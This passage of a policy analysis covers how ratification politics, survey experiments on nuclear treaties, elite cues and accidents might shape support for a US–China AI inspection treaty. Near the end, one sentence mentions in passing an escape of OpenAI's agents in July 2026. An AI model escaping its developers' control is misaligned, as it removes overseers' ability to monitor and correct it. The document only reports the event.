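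A treaty could fail at more points in the European Union. National governments approve it in the Council, usually after a majority of the European Parliament has consented. If the treaty also covers powers that member states have kept for themselves, each of the 27 normally has to ratify it as well. National security is one of those powers, so an AI inspection treaty would probably need all 27. The European Parliament has rejected a treaty under public pressure before. In 2012 it voted 478 to 39 against one on counterfeiting and online piracy, after tens of thousands of people protested that it would lead to internet surveillance. The protesters were a tiny share of Europeans, but they cared much more about the treaty than most of its supporters did.

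In China, the government submits important treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of about 175 members that decides by majority. The committee is very unlikely to reject a treaty that the party leadership wants, but the leadership watches what the United States does. China formally joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, the day after the US Senate voted to approve it. China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it, and most arms control specialists think it is waiting for the United States to do so first.

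## What could change opinion during a debate over ratification?

A campaign against an AI inspection treaty would probably reduce support for it, and experiments on nuclear agreements give some idea of how much. In one, reading a single argument against a ban on nuclear weapons cut Americans' support for joining it by 8 to 19 percentage points. In another, support for the Iran nuclear deal fell by 7 points after people read arguments for and against it. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on AI inspection, so applying these numbers to it is an inference.

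### Arguments against a popular treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans its members from having nuclear weapons. No nuclear power has joined, and the US government has tried to discredit the treaty since 2017. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) reports an experiment on 1,219 Americans that tested whether the government's arguments work. Some participants read no argument, while others read one of three government arguments: that the United States needs nuclear weapons as protection against other nuclear powers, that the ban would undermine the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, or that the ban has weak verification and enforcement. Another group got a cue from their social peers instead.

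| What people read | Change in support (points) | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification and enforcement are weak | −19.1 | −21.9 | −17.1 |
| The US needs nuclear weapons for protection | −17.0 | −27.6 | −7.5 |
| Social peers are opposed | −10.4 | −17.6 | −4.2 |
| The ban undermines the older treaty | −8.4 | −20.0 | +2.9 |

These figures come from *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)* (Daarstad, Park and Balogh, 2023), which reran the analysis, found no serious errors and added the results for women and men. The margin of error is about nine points for the whole sample and wider for each sex, so the order of the top two arguments means little, and the small rise among men is probably chance. Among people who read no argument, 72% of women and 58% of men supported joining, or about 65% overall if the sexes were equally represented. Either of the two strongest arguments would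 have reduced overall support to just under half.

Only the argument about verification clearly shifted opinion among men as well as women. The objection is that a treaty has too little inspection, so supporters of an AI treaty could answer it by pointing to the inspectors. Opponents could still say that inspectors would miss a hidden data centre.

Herzog and colleagues also found that the arguments had little effect on people's broader views of nuclear weapons, so people could turn against the treaty while still disliking the weapons. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise reduce support for it without persuading anyone that AI is safe.

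If support for an inspection treaty fell by 8 to 19 points from its 2024 level of 77%, it would drop to between 58% and 69%. The actual loss could be smaller, because the voters in favour had already read one argument against the treaty, or it could be larger in a long campaign.

The experiment on the Iran deal was more like a real debate, because people heard from both sides. In January 2022 YouGov asked 1,000 Americans for their opinion of the deal, showed them arguments for and against, and asked again. On average, support fell by 7 points, opposition rose by 3 and "don't know" rose by 4. Depending on which arguments they read, 23% to 30% of the original supporters changed their answer, compared with 16% to 20% of the original opponents. Most of the supporters who changed moved to "don't know", and supporters still outnumbered opponents afterwards.

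A fair debate may therefore make more people unsure than hostile. That still helps opponents, since a senator is unlikely to take a risk for voters who have no opinion. The results were slightly better for inspection itself. When the arguments concerned trust, including whether the IAEA could verify the deal, 10% of the original opponents switched to support, about twice as many as with other arguments. But only about 250 people read each set of arguments, so those who switched were only a handful.

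### Hawks, doves and the price of a treaty

Americans also judge a concession by who makes it. In April and May 2017, 1,200 adults read about a fictional president in 2027 in an Arctic dispute with China. The researchers randomly described him as a hawk or a dove and, separately, as a Republican or a Democrat. In half the stories he withdrew American troops and cancelled military exercises, and in the rest he left policy alone. Withdrawing raised disapproval by 35 points for a dove but only 12 for a hawk, as Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks explain in Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020). If China then responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained approval, while the dove still lost some.

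People were more confident that withdrawing troops served the national interest when a hawkish president chose to do it. But a withdrawal is a one-sided concession, with no inspectors to check what China does next. Hawkish and dovish presidents would both probably lose less public support by signing a treaty that bound both countries.

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain why senators might react in the same way. Their study consists of a mathematical model and four historical cases, so it gives no effect in percentage points. The model has three players: a president, a senator whose vote decides the outcome, and an expert senator who knows as much as the president about whether the rival will comply. If a country spends a share *m* of its resources on its military and its rival spends *r*, each player values the result at

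(1 − *m*) + *h* × *m* / (*m* + *r*)

The first part is what remains for everything else, and the second is the influence gained abroad. Hawks care more about that influence, so their *h* is higher. A player's preferred spending level is √(*hr*) − *r*.

Suppose, using invented values, that *r* is 0.2 and the country now spends 0.3. A hawk with an *h* of 1.25 would want to keep spending 0.3 and would cut only if the rival cut too. A dove with an *h* of 0.8 would want to cut to 0.2 even if the rival cut nothing. The deciding senator can therefore learn something about whether a treaty is safe from a hawk's signature but not from a dove's, because the dove would sign even if the rival was going to cheat.

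A dovish president can get around this problem by winning over the expert senator, usually with extra military spending that the treaty does not restrict. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium. The expert's endorsement counts even if everyone knows the president bargained for it, because the expert would have demanded more if the rival looked likely to cheat.

The four cases fit the model. Richard Nixon won approval for SALT I by promising submarines and bombers that he wanted anyway. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia passed with no votes against. Jimmy Carter had asked for 3% more defence spending, but Senator Sam Nunn demanded 4% or 5% in return for supporting SALT II. Barack Obama promised $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons while seeking votes for New START. Jon Kyl, the Republican he had courted most, still turned him down, and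 Obama had to win Bob Corker's endorsement instead.

Four cases are too few to rule out the simpler explanation that Republican senators obstruct Democratic presidents. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that partisanship and hawkishness are hard to tell apart in the historical record. The 2017 experiment helps separate them because it varied the president's party independently of his reputation.

In an AI debate, the dove would be a president who wanted to slow AI down anyway. Senators might suspect such a president of accepting a treaty that China would break. Donald Trump, who wants America to win the AI race, would face less suspicion. But the model also includes presidents too hawkish to accept even the other country's minimum terms, and the Trump administration's position on global governance puts him close to that group for now.

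A president could also find it harder to offer senators concessions in return for ratifying an AI treaty. Nuclear treaties covered some weapons and left presidents free to spend more on others. Offering senators new military data centres might break the treaty's cap on AI, and offering tighter export controls might lose China's support. Money for conventional weapons or for defence against cyberattacks would cause fewer problems.

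### Whether voters would follow their party

Voters do not appear in the model, which is a reasonable simplification for nuclear treaties. Just before the Senate voted on New START, 83% of Americans told Pew that they had heard little or nothing about it. Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf argue that such unfamiliarity makes opinion on arms control changeable and open to cues from experts and politicians, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control*.

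Which cues shift opinion depends on the issue. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, found that on some international issues any expert could shift opinion, even one from the other side, while on others only messages from a party mattered. AI regulation may still be closer to the first kind. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a February and March 2026 survey that asked 1,330 adults whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. Democrats and Republicans differed least on AI regulation, though the gap was still 65 points, compared with about 75 on immigration.

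Scientists and retired generals who support a treaty would therefore do well to speak out before the parties settle their positions. Trump's attack on a "globalist scheme" in September 2026 suggests the parties may do so soon.

### Terms that could win or lose support

Experiments have tested few of the terms that negotiators would argue about. The experiments on AI rules by Lundgren and Tallberg and by Gallego and colleagues did not mention visits by inspectors. No published experiment appears to have varied the nationality of AI inspectors, the access they get, or whether a rival must admit them too.

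Evidence on how the possibility of cheating affects opinion is indirect. In November 2019 Mattes and Weeks surveyed another 1,455 Americans and found that they disapproved more of reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk, because they did not trust the other country to keep its commitments. Americans who see China's leader as a hawk would presumably be harder to persuade to support an AI treaty.

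The prospect of cheating might affect officials' opinions differently from voters'. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2015) studied its effect on elites experimentally in *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation*. Researchers could run a similar experiment about AI with legislators and their staff.

Testing the terms properly would take a fairly large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups, when a share *p* of people support the treaty, each group needs about

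16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

people. If support is near 50%, that means 400 per group to detect a ten-point effect and 1,600 to detect a five-point effect. A survey comparing four kinds of inspection team could therefore need 6,400 people to detect differences that might decide a close vote. In a conjoint experiment each person judges several treaties, so a smaller sample would do.

### Accidents and other events

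Opinion on AI regulation barely changed in the first half of 2026, but opposition to local data centres rose quickly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated its spring survey with 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, and the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%. Both changes could be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's area rose from 49% to 61%, according to Annenberg's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

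Protests had spread to dozens of states by the summer, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres. Unfamiliarity with AI evidently did not cause the rise in opposition, because heavy users were about as opposed (60%) as people who never used it (64%). Abstract views of a technology can apparently stay the same while views of something concrete and local shift by 12 points in four months. Most people would find foreign inspectors arriving in a particular town less abstract than an international treaty.

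Nuclear accidents moved opinion further. In CBS News polls, 69% of Americans approved of building more nuclear power plants in 1977. Approval fell to 46% in April 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident, and to 34% in 1986, after Chernobyl. It had recovered to 57% by 2008, then dropped to 43% after Fukushima in 2011. The polls were years apart, so the accidents may not explain all of each drop, but the drops are large enough to suggest that a serious AI accident could change opinion more than any argument in the experiments did.

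It is less clear that such a change would help inspectors. The polls measured support for nuclear power, and someone who turns against a technology may want to ban it at home instead of negotiating over it abroad. The first international agreements after Chernobyl, reached five months later, committed governments to report accidents and help each other in emergencies, but gave nobody a right to inspect. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 is similarly modest.

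The effect of an AI disaster on public opinion would depend largely on whose system failed. If a Chinese model caused it, Americans would have a new reason both to want inspectors in China and to distrust Beijing. If an American model did, they might simply want Washington to be stricter. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 could have supplied some evidence, but Annenberg's second survey ended on 19 July, too early to capture much of the public reaction.

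Events unrelated to the technology can matter as much. One historian of the SALT II debate thinks the Senate would have approved the treaty in the second half of August 1979, months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Then a dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba delayed the hearings, and the hostage crisis in Iran followed.

Public support for a treaty may be steadier than senators' support. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024) describes a survey of 5,002 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, conducted in September and October 2023, during Russia's war in Ukraine. More than 85% in every country supported a new nuclear arms control treaty with Russia, and most did not see Russia's behaviour towards Ukraine as an obstacle to negotiating one. But respondents were answering a general question about a treaty nobody had drafted, and most knew little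 about arms control.

### The arguments in an AI debate

Researchers have tested some of the arguments that the two sides would use over an AI treaty, but mostly on other subjects.

| Argument | Side | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| A global agency would have too much control | Against | Yes, for AI inspection: 58% found it convincing, but 77% still favoured the treaty |
| America would fall behind China | Against | Only for domestic limits on AI, where support fell by 16 points |
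| China would cheat | Against | Only for nuclear treaties: over a third in five countries called it the best argument against one with China |
| Inspectors would miss violations | Against | Only for the nuclear ban, where a similar argument cost 19 points |
| Inspectors would take trade secrets or spy | Against | Not for AI |
| Inspectors would see people's private data | Against | No |
| The dangers of AI cross borders | For | Yes, for AI inspection: 85% found it convincing |
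| China would have to admit inspectors too | For | Not for AI |
| AI companies need independent checks | For | Not for foreign inspectors |

The effect on support has not been measured even for the two arguments that voters rated in the 2024 survey. Everyone who considered the treaty read both, so there was no comparison group.

Distrust of AI companies should weaken the argument that inspections would expose trade secrets, at least when the concern is company profits. In the US, 74% of people have little or no trust in AI company leaders, so few will worry that an inspection might cost OpenAI money. Opponents would do better to describe the secrets as the nation's. The AI Policy Institute found that most voters want to keep American AI technology from foreign governments, and people who distrust a company can still oppose China getting its models.

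Privacy objections could be more damaging than either. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security and 6% expected it to help, the worst result among the 13 areas it covered. A claim that foreign inspectors could read people's conversations with a chatbot would alarm many people who don't care about trade secrets. Negotiators could prepare for this by barring inspectors from customers' data, which inspectors would not need to measure how much computing a company used for training.

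AI companies may have some influence on the debate. Voters would expect them to complain about inspectors and might pay little attention if they did, just as senators learn little when a dove signs a treaty. A company that said it would accept foreign inspectors would be harder to dismiss, because it would be taking on a burden. Chemical companies reassured Republican senators in this way in 1997.
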